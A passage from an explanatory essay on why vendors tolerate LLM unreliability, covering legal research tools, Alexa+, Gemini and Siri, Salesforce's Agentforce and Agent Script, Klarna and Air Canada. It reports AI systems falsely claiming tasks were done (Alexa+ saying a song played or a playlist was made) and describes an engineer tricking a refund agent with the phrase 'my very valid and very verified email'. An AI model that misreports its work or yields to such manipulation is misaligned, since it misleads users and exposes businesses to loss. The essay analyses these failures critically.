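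Investors were even more enthusiastic about newcomers, valuing Harvey, a start-up that sells an LLM-based assistant to law firms, at $3 billion in February 2025 and $8 billion that December. On 3 February 2026, Thomson Reuters's shares fell about 16% and RELX's about 14% after Anthropic released legal tools for its assistant, Claude. The Stanford test had caused no comparable fall in 2024. As with Alphabet, investors reacted much more strongly to a rival that might take customers than to published errors.

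These figures may explain why the publishers moved quickly in 2023. Magesh and colleagues also mention that once-proprietary court records have been entering the public domain, which weakens the publishers' main advantage over start-ups. But subscription revenue would also rise if lawyers found the tools useful. Lawyers could still use keyword search if they preferred it.

### Why punishing lawyers has not fixed the tools

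In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *United States v. Farris* on a brief first drafted with CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. According to the court, the court-appointed lawyer Steven Howe had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel to produce the draft. Howe worked on it for six hours and filed it under the name "CoCounsel Skill Results", which made the judges suspicious. They found three quotations that did not exist and two misdescribed cases. The brief said that in one of those cases the court had reversed a longer sentence, when the court had upheld it.

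All the authorities in the brief were real, so checking that the links worked would not have revealed a problem. The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline. It cited the study by Magesh and colleagues to warn lawyers that tools from trusted providers can be wrong. The court did not penalize Thomson Reuters, which was not a party to the case.

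*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something that was not in it. Many of the people involved had no lawyer, and Afane and colleagues note that most of the incidents reported by the time of their study came from consumer chatbots, not legal research products. The total is therefore weak evidence about the error rates of Westlaw or Lexis. But in another case that Demir describes, from October 2026, a person who had written several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

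Lawyers have not forced the sellers to do better, partly because the penalties for errors fall on the people who were supposed to check the answers. As in the model by De Chiara and colleagues, a developer has little reason to pay for accuracy its customers cannot see, as long as the expert is blamed for mistakes.

Law firms also find accuracy hard to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that the large firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half without producing hard metrics, because checking the output took so much work that it was difficult to measure any time saved. LexisNexis's terms of service prohibited automated queries, which made large tests even harder. A firm that cannot measure errors may judge a product by who else has bought it, and the marketing encourages this. Thomson Reuters' *Beyond chatbots* cites adoption by 85% of the hundred largest American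 law firms as "market validation". The same page says only that the product "reduces hallucination risk". This is a more careful claim than the company made in 2023, so criticism has had some effect.

The time saved matters most. Suppose a tool answers in one minute a question that would take a lawyer 23 minutes, and cites five cases that take four minutes each to read. A lawyer who reads them all saves only two minutes, while one who skips the reading saves 22. At $300 an hour, the extra 20 minutes are worth $100. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 over false AI citations in 2026. With a penalty of that size, skipping the check would save money unless more than about one in 390 unchecked answers led to a sanction. This leaves out the harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation, which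 may well be larger but which a busy lawyer can easily overlook.

Lawyers have less reason to skip checking when errors are easy to find, because opposing lawyers look for them too. An invented case takes seconds to expose, but a wrong description of a real case can go unnoticed until somebody reads the opinion. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. The threat of sanctions therefore gives vendors a stronger reason to eliminate invented cases than subtle misstatements, which matches what they promised.

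A second model can catch some wrong citations at little cost. Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several listed holdings (what a court decided) the passage was citing. In 1,670 cases the right holding was not listed, so the correct response was "none of these", but six generative models still picked a wrong holding between 38% and 86% of the time. Demir also tested decision models, which are built on LLMs but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting the best generative model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the wrong citations and kept nearly all the correct ones. A decision model costs a small fraction of a cent per question, so the price of this check can't explain why a publisher would leave it out.

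A vendor that added such a check would still have to tell customers "no supporting case found" more often, while a rival's tool kept supplying cases. Meanwhile, California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that every authority they cite exists and is accurate, and the Texas Supreme Court has proposed that anyone who signs a filing must vouch for its citations and quotations. Demir describes both proposals as putting the duty on the people who file the documents, not on the companies that sell the tools.

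## Voice assistants give up fixed commands

Anyone who asks a speaker to turn on the kitchen light knows at once whether it worked, whereas a lawyer may never notice that a research tool has misdescribed a case. The person who suffers from the speaker's error is also usually the customer. Yet since Amazon, Google and Apple rebuilt their voice assistants around LLMs, users of all three have complained that basic commands fail. This suggests that hidden quality is not the only problem, because if it were, sellers would have protected their assistants' reliability at simple tasks.

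### From a spoken phrase to a switched lamp

The older assistants handled a request such as "Set the bedroom lamp to 40 percent" in four steps. Speech recognition turned the sound into text. The software then matched the text to an intent, one of a list of things it could do, such as changing a lamp's brightness. Next it filled in the intent's blanks, called slots, with the lamp and the brightness level. Finally, it called one function, a command the lamp's maker had provided, with those two values.

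Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech calls voice assistants that rely on fixed commands "template matchers" in Digitpatrox's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), which reprints an article by Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge. Amazon's Werner Vogels recalls in *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, that developers had to anticipate exact phrases and maintain long lists of them, while users had to remember formulas such as "Alexa, ask" followed by an app's name.

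This design was never fully rule-based, because speech recognition, and often the choice of intent, depends on a statistical model. But a developer can list every function the assistant might call and, after a failure, see which intent and slots the software chose. When nothing matches, the assistant usually apologizes and takes no action.

In the new design, an LLM composes the function calls itself. *New developer tools to build LLM-powered experiences with Alexa* (Yoshitake, 2023) explains Amazon's version, in which developers describe each function in ordinary English. When a request arrives, Amazon's software adds context, such as the earlier conversation, and passes everything to the model. The model picks a function and supplies the values, the software runs the call, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. A user can then start a robot vacuum by saying "the floor is dirty".

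The maker still lists the actions the vacuum accepts, such as start, stop and pause. A checker can read that list but can't predict which sentences will trigger each action. The model has more freedom with other devices. If someone asks for lights "like a misty forest", the model chooses the colours.

Some rules also become instructions that the model may not follow. In one of Yoshitake's code samples, a function that books restaurant tables comes with the note "confirm with the user before reserving". In the old design, a programmer could make that confirmation a step that always runs. In this sample, the confirmation depends on the model following the note, unless the developer also enforces it in code.

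### How small errors multiply

Tuohy found that Alexa+, Amazon's new assistant, could act on "I want it dimmer in here and warmer". A request like that might take three calls: one to find the devices in the room, one to dim the lights and one to turn up the heating. If each call succeeds 97% of the time and the failures are unrelated, all three succeed about 91% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). Ten such calls would all succeed only about 74% of the time.

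Failures often have a common cause, such as a misheard word, and then the calls tend to fail together. If they always failed together, the three-call chain would work 97% of the time. Its success rate can't fall below 91%, because the three failure rates of 3% add up to 9%. Retries also help. If the assistant notices half of its failed calls and retries each one once, the chain succeeds about 95% of the time.

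A household that makes 20 requests a day would see about four failures a week at a 97% success rate and about twelve at 91%. At 99.9%, it would see about one every seven weeks, which is closer to the reliability people expect of a light switch.

The old design also depends on a series of steps, and one misheard word can make it fail. But once the software has the right text and a matching template, it has only one call left to make, and the same words lead to the same action. Riedl points to two new sources of error in the LLM design. The model has to write each call in exactly the right format, and its output is partly random, so it may interpret the same request differently on different days. For example, after the upgrade to Alexa+, Tuohy's coffee machine no longer ran its usual routine reliably, and the assistant gave a different explanation almost every time.

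### What the new assistants do better

Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) makes the best case for the change. Its reviewer, Daniel Wroclawski, used Alexa+ for several weeks and found it much better than its predecessor. He could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering the lamp's official name, and when he said the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the fan. He could also control several devices with one sentence. The old Alexa had regularly failed to understand his five-year-old son, who pauses and repeats words, but Alexa+ understood him almost every time.

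Someone who doesn't know the right phrase can't use a system of fixed commands, so these are gains in reliability as well as convenience. Tuohy remembers the old assistants almost always turning on the lights, but only for people who used precise names. Whether the old design proves more reliable in a test therefore depends on how many of the requests fit its templates.

Alexa+ can also write fixed rules for its users. Wroclawski asked it to turn on the backyard lights if a camera detected motion in the middle of the night, and it created a routine for the hours from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Previously, users had to set this up with tedious checkboxes in the Alexa app. Users don't have to trust an LLM as much when it writes a rule once, which they can inspect, as when it reinterprets the request every night. But the assistant still has to run the routine, and Tuohy found Alexa+ less reliable at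 that than the old version.

### Three launches

| Assistant | First shown | Reached users |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Alexa+ | September 2023, as a preview | Early access from March 2025, all of the United States in early 2026 |
| Google's Gemini for Home | 2025 | Early access from October 2025, a new speaker in June 2026 |
| Apple's new Siri | June 2024 | Autumn 2026 |

Amazon presented the finished design, Alexa+, on 26 February 2025, priced at $20 a month (Goldman, 2025, *Amazon’s new AI-powered Alexa is finally here*). Kevin Roose of The New York Times soon found it "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks", according to 9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri*. In Roose's tests, it ignored requests to cancel an alarm. Amazon executives admitted they still had "edges to sand".

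Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices division, told Tuohy that unreliable commands were one reason Alexa+ was still in early access. The interview appears in AllMind's *The problems with AI in the smart home*, a reprint of another Verge article, from October 2025. Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States a few months later.

Complaints continued as Alexa+ reached other countries. Martin Thalberg had used Alexa for years to control lights, timers and the radio. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he described switching the new version off after a week because it had spoiled what used to work.

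Google was more cautious and offered two assistants. A restricted version of Gemini handles lights, timers and music, while a freer version, Gemini Live, holds conversations but can't operate anything in the home. Google split them because LLMs are "not so good at doing the same thing over and over again", as Anish Kattukaran, who leads its smart-home products, told Tuohy. In Gizmodo's *Voice Assistants Are Begging for a Do-Over*, he said that simple commands have to "work 10 out of 10 times". Google intends to merge the two assistants eventually.

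The restricted version also drew complaints. In early 2026, Gizmodo's *New Voice Assistants Are Officially a Whiff (for Now)* reported that, after a couple of months of use, the reviewer found it slower than Google Assistant, about as good in performance and sometimes worse. In June, Pero (2026) still found it "deflating" in *Google Home Speaker Review*. Diaz (2026) reported in *Gemini acting funny?* that Google released a large update at the end of October to deal with such problems. A household that switches can't keep the old assistant on one bedside speaker for alarms, because all of its compatible devices then use Gemini, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*.

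Apple took a different risk by advertising features before releasing them. In June 2024 it demonstrated a Siri that could draw on a user's personal information and operate apps, and that September it advertised these features with the iPhone 16. In March 2025 it postponed them and withdrew the advertisements. Gizmodo attributes the delay to doubts about Siri's performance. According to 9to5Mac, Apple had tried to join Siri's deterministic software to a generative layer, but reportedly had to start over.

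The new Siri arrived in autumn 2026, partly powered by Google's Gemini. In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Persaud (2026) calls it a huge upgrade. Siri found a friend's message about the airport transfer and the dates of a holiday in Persaud's email, but it sometimes fell silent after a question.

Apple's $299 kitchen display, HomeView, went on sale on 13 November. Keverenge (2026), in *Apple's buggy HomeView launch is making Google Home look good*, collected forum complaints that Siri struggled to set timers and play music on it. Some buyers returned the device within days, and Apple promised a December update to fix some of Siri's faults. The posts can't show how common the problems are, but they suggest that about a year and a half of extra work did not make the LLM design dependable at the simplest tasks.

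### Apple pays iPhone buyers

In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit over the postponed features, without admitting fault. The terms published in MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* show that the plaintiffs were customers, although Nellis (2026) called it a shareholder lawsuit in Reuters' *Apple Settles Lawsuit Over Late Siri AI Features For $250 Million*. The money goes to people in the United States who bought one of seven iPhone models between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, and each claimant receives a payment per phone.

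The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* explains the likely source of the confusion. The settled case, *Landsheft v. Apple*, alleged false advertising under California's consumer law. Shareholders sued separately, alleging that the same advertising inflated Apple's share price. Their case was still open in May, and Apple had asked the judge to dismiss it.

Claimants receive $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people claim. About 36 million owners are eligible, so the $250 million fund comes to roughly $7 each. At $25 per phone, it would run out after ten million phones, even without legal fees. A penalty of that size gives a company little reason to wait until a feature works before advertising it.

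Apple's advertisements partly resembled AI washing because they promoted AI features that customers could not yet use, although Apple did later deliver a new Siri. It is less clear whether its executives knew in 2024 how far the features were from ready. A trial would probably have forced Apple to hand over internal documents on that question, but the case was settled. The documents may still emerge if the shareholders' case goes ahead.

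### A test of 135 tasks

The largest published count of failures is in technology writer David Pogue's *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*. In August 2026 Pogue reported giving Alexa+ 135 tasks, many of them from Amazon's own list of things to try, and filming the session. Alexa+ got about half right. Calendar commands worked flawlessly, and ordering a ride by voice impressed Pogue. But a request for a video about bicycle valves brought up news about the Iran war, and Alexa+ kept asking which of two services should deliver a Thai meal even after Pogue had answered several times.

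Other failures were harder to interpret. When Pogue asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five", Alexa+ played two different pieces and then nothing, but still said the song should be playing. After hours of troubleshooting, Pogue found that Alexa+ had mistaken a paid Spotify account for a free one, which can't play chosen songs. A fixed command would also have failed with the wrong account information, but an accurate error message would have saved most of those hours. In another case, Alexa+ said it had made a new playlist of Broadway opening numbers, and then played a finale. It hadn't made a playlist, because that feature doesn't work with Spotify.

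A voice assistant that sometimes says a task is done when it isn't gives users more to check, even in a market where most errors are obvious. If it had said "I can't do that," they would have known to look for another way.

Amazon replied that Pogue's account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having", and said it was fixing several of the bugs. It also said customers were using Alexa+ more and more, but it gave no numbers, and usage would also rise if customers had to repeat failed commands.

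The failure rate in Pogue's test, half of 135 tasks, is a poor estimate of how often Alexa+ fails in an ordinary home. Pogue tested many advertised novelties that most people seldom ask for, such as generating a podcast, and one wrong account setting spoiled several tasks. The result is better evidence about Amazon's marketing, since Amazon should be able to make its own examples work. It doesn't show that Alexa+ is worse than the old Alexa, which would have failed many of the same tasks because it lacked the features they required.

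Roose, Tuohy, Thalberg and Wroclawski had all used the old Alexa, but they compared it with the new one largely from memory. The old assistants had also been getting worse. Wroclawski had begun moving devices away from Alexa about two years earlier because it had become less reliable, and Android Authority's *How Google plans to fix its smart home mess* (2025) describes a similar decline at Google. Someone who remembers the old Alexa at its best will judge the new one more harshly than someone who remembers the old one in its last year.

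A matched test would put both assistants in the same home and give them the same recorded commands on several days. It would score simple commands separately from loose requests, and refusals separately from wrong actions. If one assistant gets 99% of simple commands right and the other 97%, a tester would need to give each about 770 commands to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The test would be tedious but inexpensive. Thalberg's experience shows that users can still go back to the old Alexa, so the comparison is still possible. No outside group appears to have published such a test.

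Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Tuohy that the newer assistants were less reliable in his research, although people like talking to them. The reviewers also found them less reliable for simple commands. Until someone publishes a matched test, the fairest conclusion is that the old design was probably more reliable for people who knew its phrases and clearly worse for everyone else.

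### Why the companies switched

Amazon had a financial reason to give up a design that worked, because setting timers reliably earned it nothing. *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant* reports over 600 million Alexa devices, whose owners used them more for timers, sports scores and music than for buying things. Ars Technica's *Alexa's survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (September 2025) reported that Alexa was not making money and that Amazon expected the new subscription to change this.

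Amazon can earn more from Alexa+ through subscriptions and shopping. It probably doesn't expect many people to buy the subscription alone, since Prime membership costs $15 a month and includes it. Vogels describes a customer who asks for "rustic white picture frames, around 11 by 17", narrows the choice in conversation and then buys. Fixed commands handle this kind of shopping badly because nobody can write templates for every product and preference.

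Google also planned to charge, announcing free and paid versions in *Gemini for Home*. Tuohy concluded that both companies saw generative AI as the source of recurring income that the smart home had lacked. Kattukaran gave Android Authority a technical reason for replacing the ten-year-old software, saying that more "band-aid" fixes would only have prolonged the stagnation, but acknowledged that many existing users would have been content with them.

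Riedl believes the companies most want to chain services together, so that one spoken request can set off a sequence nobody programmed in advance. The old assistants could not do that. Jain describes the choice as trading some accuracy for a wider range of abilities. On this view, the companies switched because the new design is more general, and they accepted that it would handle simple commands less well for a while.

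The new design saves labour for the outside developers who connect their products, because they no longer have to maintain lists of phrases. The switch is hard to explain as a way to save computing, since an LLM does more computing per request than a template matcher, and Tuohy often waited ten seconds or more for a response.

Commercial pressure explains the timing of the launches better than it explains their design. Amazon previewed its LLM less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, but did not release it until 2025. Fortune (2024) found that Amazon and Apple had both struggled to fit generative AI into software built for other purposes. Pogue guesses that executives released Alexa+ under pressure to deliver AI quickly, but offers no evidence from inside the company. Jain says instead that technology companies release products early, collect data from users and improve the products over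 a few years.

Apple earns its money from devices and charged nothing extra for Siri, so the subscription motive is weaker. But it had phones to sell, and in 2024 it built the iPhone 16 campaign around features it could not deliver for another two years. Pressure from investors or rivals to show an AI plan could explain this, but Apple's managers may also have misjudged how long the work would take. Apple then resisted the same pressure by holding the product back when it performed badly.

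The companies went ahead even though people could hear the assistants fail. Buyers who notice failures protect reliability only if they can pay more for a reliable product or leave an unreliable one. Most had paid nothing for the old assistant beyond the price of the speaker, and many had spent hundreds of dollars on devices set up for one company's system. In the two-firm model discussed earlier, such ties let a firm keep customers who would otherwise leave because of a worse product. Buyers of a new product don't yet have these ties, and dissatisfied HomeView owners returned theirs.

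### Home Assistant tries fixed commands first

Home Assistant, free software for running a smart home, divides the work differently. Its *Building the AI-powered local smart home* explains that the voice assistant first compares a request with a list of fixed commands and carries out any match without an LLM. If nothing matches, the request goes to an LLM, but only if the user has chosen to connect one. For example, "Turn on the kitchen light" matches a fixed command, while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" needs the LLM.

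The fixed commands and the LLM share recent requests. After the fixed commands handle "Add milk to my shopping list", someone can just say "Add rice". That request goes to the LLM, which has access to the earlier one and can add rice to the same list.

Suppose 80% of a household's requests are simple and the rest are loosely worded. Fixed commands get 99.5% of the simple requests right, while an LLM gets 97% of the simple requests and 90% of the loosely worded ones right. An assistant that sends everything to the LLM then fails 4.4% of the time, and one that tries fixed commands first and uses the LLM for the rest fails 2.4% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and Home Assistant has not published error rates for the combination. The advantage of trying fixed commands first shrinks if people make mostly loosely worded requests, or if a fixed command matches a sentence that meant something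 else.

The non-profit Open Home Foundation runs the project and has no investors. It pays for its work by selling hardware and an optional cloud subscription, so it doesn't need its assistant to bring in shopping or advertising income. As the market-pressure explanation predicts, the foundation kept the checkable design for simple tasks, while the two companies looking for new income from their assistants did not.

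Other differences might explain it just as well. Home Assistant's users tend to be enthusiasts who name their own devices and want everything to run at home, where an LLM may run slowly on a small computer. The project cites speed as a reason for trying fixed commands first. Amazon has to serve many more homes, including people who never learned a command. Still, fixed commands with an LLM as a fallback would have given those people most of what Alexa+ offers, and Home Assistant had built such a fallback before Amazon opened Alexa+ to all of the United States. Google came closer to this design with its restricted version of Gemini, although an LLM still interprets each request.

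## Salesforce brings fixed rules back to customer service

Salesforce sells the software in which many companies keep their customer records. Its customer-service product now resembles Home Assistant's design, with fixed rules for some steps and an LLM for the rest. Unlike Home Assistant, Salesforce started by having an LLM make most of the decisions, in the first version of Agentforce, its product for building AI agents. About a year after the launch, Salesforce announced a way for its customers to set fixed rules for some of those decisions.

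### What Benioff promised

Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, launched Agentforce at the company's Dreamforce conference in September 2024. A business writes instructions for an AI agent in ordinary English and connects the agent to its records. The agent answers customers and carries out tasks such as looking up an order. According to Computer Weekly's *Salesforce execs at TDX 25*, Benioff pitched Agentforce against the AI "copilots" of Microsoft and Google, and asked how much productivity the billions spent on copilots had bought.

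Salesforce told investors in February 2025 that Agentforce had handled 380,000 conversations on its own help site, resolving 84% and passing 2% to a person. In the other 14%, the customer apparently got neither a solution nor a person. Benioff later said that Agentforce handled most of the company's service enquiries and had let it cut about 4,000 support jobs, according to Wallstreetcn's *Illusions" affect "reliability"! Salesforce executives say "trust in large models has declined* (2025). He put the accuracy of Salesforce's agents at around 93%. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Morgan considers this well short of what large companies expect from important processes.

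Salesforce cut its own support staff, which was a more convincing signal than a demonstration because the company would be among the first to suffer if the agent failed. But it saves the wages immediately, while dissatisfied customers may take years to leave.

### What customers ran into

The first version of Agentforce gave an LLM a list of topics, let it pick one, and then repeatedly asked it which action to take next. A business could hide some topics or actions with a simple filter, but it could not make one action always follow another. To try to enforce an order, it could only write instructions full of words like "always" and "only". Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won't Get You Predictable AI Agents* put the success rate of such instructions at 95% and called a 5% failure rate on order returns "a dealbreaker for most companies".

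Agentforce's chief technology officer, Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, said that LLMs begin to omit instructions when given more than eight, according to Wallstreetcn. The home-security company Vivint, which used Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers, had instructed its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation. The agent sometimes failed to send it, and nobody could explain why. Vivint and Salesforce fixed this with a trigger that sends the survey every time, without involving the LLM.

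Other agents drifted off task. Phil Mui, who led the engineering, gives the example of a home builder's agent helping someone fill in an enquiry form. If the person asks about the weather in Austin, the agent may answer and not return to the form. Mui wrote in *Agentforce's Agent Graph* in October 2025 that the most sophisticated customers were struggling with this problem.

Rules caused trouble too. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes a service agent at the company that was so helpful it recommended competitors' software. Salesforce told it never to mention another firm's product, and the agent became useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. Salesforce eventually fixed this with a looser instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. The LLM did better with more freedom on a question that takes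 judgement.

### One refund request in Agent Script

Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes how a Salesforce engineer tried to trick an experimental refund agent in early 2025 by typing "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted the phrase as proof of identity and prepared to pay. No customer was involved, but the case shows that a written instruction to verify identity can fail when an LLM decides whether someone has complied.

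In October 2025, Salesforce announced Agent Script, a small programming language for such cases. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics*, lines under an arrow symbol run as ordinary code, and text after a vertical bar goes to the LLM as a request. Software translates the script into an Agent Graph, a map of tasks and the permitted moves between them. Another program follows that map during the conversation.

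Suppose a customer tells a shop, "My kettle leaks and I want my money back." The table shows how the request moves through an agent built with the methods described by Mui and in Salesforce's guide for software architects.

| Step | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Recognise this as a refund request | A language model, often a small specialised one |
| Ask for an email address and order number | The LLM chooses the words |
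| Match the email to the account | Fixed code |
| Check the purchase date, the price and any earlier refund | Fixed code |
| Make the refund action available | Fixed code, only if every check has passed |
| Start the refund | The LLM calls the action, and the amount comes from the order record |
| Tell the customer | The LLM writes the reply |

The LLM's list of tools doesn't include the refund action until the checks pass, so a customer can't talk the agent into using it before then. The LLM could still falsely tell the customer that a refund is on its way, because the restriction doesn't cover what it writes.

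Fixed rules can also have gaps. Salesforce's tutorial *Enforce Business Rules with Variables and Action Filters* describes a hotel's agent that gives $500 of credit to the hotel's best customers and $250 to the next tier. The agent can't issue a second credit in the same session, but the variable that prevents this resets with each new session, so a guest could come back and collect again. Salesforce points this out and advises real hotels to check the guest's whole stay. The tutorial also leaves the dollar amount in an instruction to the LLM, so the fixed rule controls who can get a credit but apparently not how much.

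A fixed check can fail to run. According to the architects' guide, if the LLM decides to show the customer an action's result directly, the software leaves the loop early and skips a check that the developer placed after the LLM's turn. An auditor who reads only the script could easily miss this.

In the kettle example, an auditor could use the records to see what the customer wrote, which part of the agent took over, whether the email matched, and when the refund went out. Salesforce says its session log holds the customer's messages, the agent's replies, the reasoning steps and the safety checks. A more detailed log arranges every LLM call and piece of code in a tree, with a time and a status for each. Scott (2026) explains in *Agent Platform Tracing* that each business has to switch this log on and that it doesn't cover earlier conversations.

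A status of "OK" means only that a step ran. In Scott's example, a search for a customer account is marked "OK" although it found nothing, and the agent carried on with another LLM call. The auditor can follow the fixed steps exactly and rerun them, but can't be sure that the LLM would choose the same words again. Salesforce has published the code that translates the script, but not the program that runs it, so outsiders have to trust that the lock works as described.

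### Lost trust or a planned hybrid

In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives had become less confident in LLMs and were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on LLMs. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago".

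A Salesforce spokesperson objected that Parulekar had been talking about customers who were moving from experiments to everyday use, according to *Salesforce Refines Agentforce Strategy as Enterprise AI Moves From Experimentation to Scale* (Harikrishnan, 2025). Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, told Morgan that the company had said from the start that "the LLM alone is not sufficient".

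There is evidence for that. In March 2025, nine months before the report, Salesforce's product chief David Schmaier told developers that "an LLM is necessary but insufficient", according to Computer Weekly. But he was mainly arguing that an LLM needs a company's data and existing applications. Making the agent follow steps in a fixed order is a separate change, and Salesforce's own guide says the earlier Agentforce had no way to do it. The guide also says that "the agent decided" is no defence in a compliance review.

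Salesforce probably planned a hybrid, but with far fewer fixed steps than it later needed. It changed the plan because customers had problems. The report in The Information can't have caused the change, since Salesforce had announced Agent Script two months earlier.

Cost was another reason to return to fixed rules. Under the old design, a simple exchange took at least three LLM calls, and a longer task took five or more. Wallstreetcn reports that Vivint's survey trigger was both cheaper and more dependable. Some customers pay Salesforce per conversation, so Salesforce saves money when it handles those conversations with fewer LLM calls. The return to rules is therefore weaker evidence about reliability than it would be if rules had cost more.

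### What Salesforce has reported since

Agent Script became generally available in February 2026. Salesforce claims on its product page, *Agent Script*, that the product "eliminates random deviations". That claim is too strong, because an LLM still interprets requests and writes replies.

In September Salesforce released a set of ready-made agents that differ in how much they decide for themselves. It promotes Marshall, a back-office agent, for its fixed execution and its record of every action. Hunter, a sales agent, pursues a goal for weeks and chooses which tasks to complete. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*, notes that the announcement didn't explain how a business sets the limits on what Hunter may do without approval. Salesforce also seems to regard the rules as temporary, since in its account of the "intern" phase it expects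 scripts to loosen as agents prove reliable.

On 2 December 2026 Benioff told analysts that Salesforce was seeing "incredible acceleration in adoption and consumption of our AI products". The shares still fell more than 10% after hours because the company's sales forecast disappointed investors, according to Wheatley's *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026). Salesforce counted 7.2 billion tasks by its agents and AI features in the quarter, compared with a restated 4 billion in an earlier period (EconoTimes, *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3*, 2026). In August it said annualised Agentforce revenue was up 240%, but it has now stopped reporting that revenue, according to Jadeja's *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue. Here's What It Means for Shareholders* (2026).

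A task count doesn't measure how many tasks went wrong, so investors still can't tell whether fixed rules have reduced errors, though Salesforce's customers can tell, at least for their own agents.

### Klarna's 700 agents

The Swedish payments company Klarna built an assistant for its own customers using OpenAI's models. In February 2024 it announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to profit that year. It also said that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, and that a typical problem took under two minutes to resolve instead of eleven.

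The figure of 700 is plausible. At eleven minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for some 2,600 people handling one chat at a time, but human agents usually handle several at once. The figure doesn't measure how well the assistant did the work, and Klarna published no error rate that outsiders could check.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept its AI assistant, however, and said that November that it was doing the work of about 850 human agents.

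Both announcements came while Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed confidentially in November 2024, published its prospectus in March 2025, postponed the sale in April when markets fell, and listed in New York that September. Private investors had cut its valuation from about $46 billion in 2021 to under $7 billion in 2022, so it had good reason to present itself as a company that could grow without hiring, and the 2024 claim fit that purpose.

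Klarna's 2025 admission is harder to explain as a performance for investors, because the company could have waited four months until after its listing. Perhaps complaints had become too costly, or perhaps Klarna thought promising human help would reassure investors who doubted the first story. Klarna had replaced people with an LLM, so its experience is weak evidence of whether an LLM is better or worse than written rules.

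### Air Canada answers for its chatbot

A business may be liable for what its AI agent tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the dispute over a bereavement fare described earlier, the airline argued in effect that it was not to blame for the wrong advice, because the chatbot was legally distinct from the company. The tribunal disagreed, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate.

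The ruling does not establish that the chatbot was generative, and the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on whether it was. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it doesn't bind other courts. Its practical lesson is that a business can't shift the blame to its software, which gives businesses a reason to ask vendors for better controls.

### Which errors a business will pay to fix

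Companies that buy Agentforce can see errors that a single user can't. If an agent mishandles 5% of returns, each shopper sees at most one failure, but a shop with 10,000 returns a month has about 500 failures in its own accounts. Vivint could find its missing surveys by comparing two numbers. In the two-firm model discussed earlier, a firm profits from reliability when enough buyers recognise it, and nearly every large customer can recognise it in steps like returns and surveys.

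Those customers could also decline to spend more. In October 2025, 12,000 of Salesforce's more than 150,000 customers used Agentforce. In Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents*, Nancy Xu, a Salesforce vice president, said that predictability was one of the biggest barriers for companies that had tried agents and wanted to use them fully. An impressive demonstration could persuade a company to try an agent, but Salesforce needed the agent to follow procedures before the company would buy much more, so in this case competition for revenue favoured the design that is easier to check.

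That pressure is strongest where the business bears the loss. Most of Salesforce's examples of fixed steps concern identity checks, refunds, credits and transfers, where a mistake can send money to the wrong person. If an AI agent wrongly talks a customer out of a valid refund, the business saves money and its accounts show no discrepancy. Unless the customer complains, as Moffatt did, the business may never look for the error, and it has little reason to pay Salesforce to prevent it.

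## Credit scoring, where lenders must give reasons

A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, so it wants accurate predictions. It learns much less about mistaken refusals, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. US law gives refused applicants some protection by requiring lenders to explain their refusals. This duty favours models whose decisions are easy to explain, and lenders have used such models for decades.

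### A scorecard for one applicant

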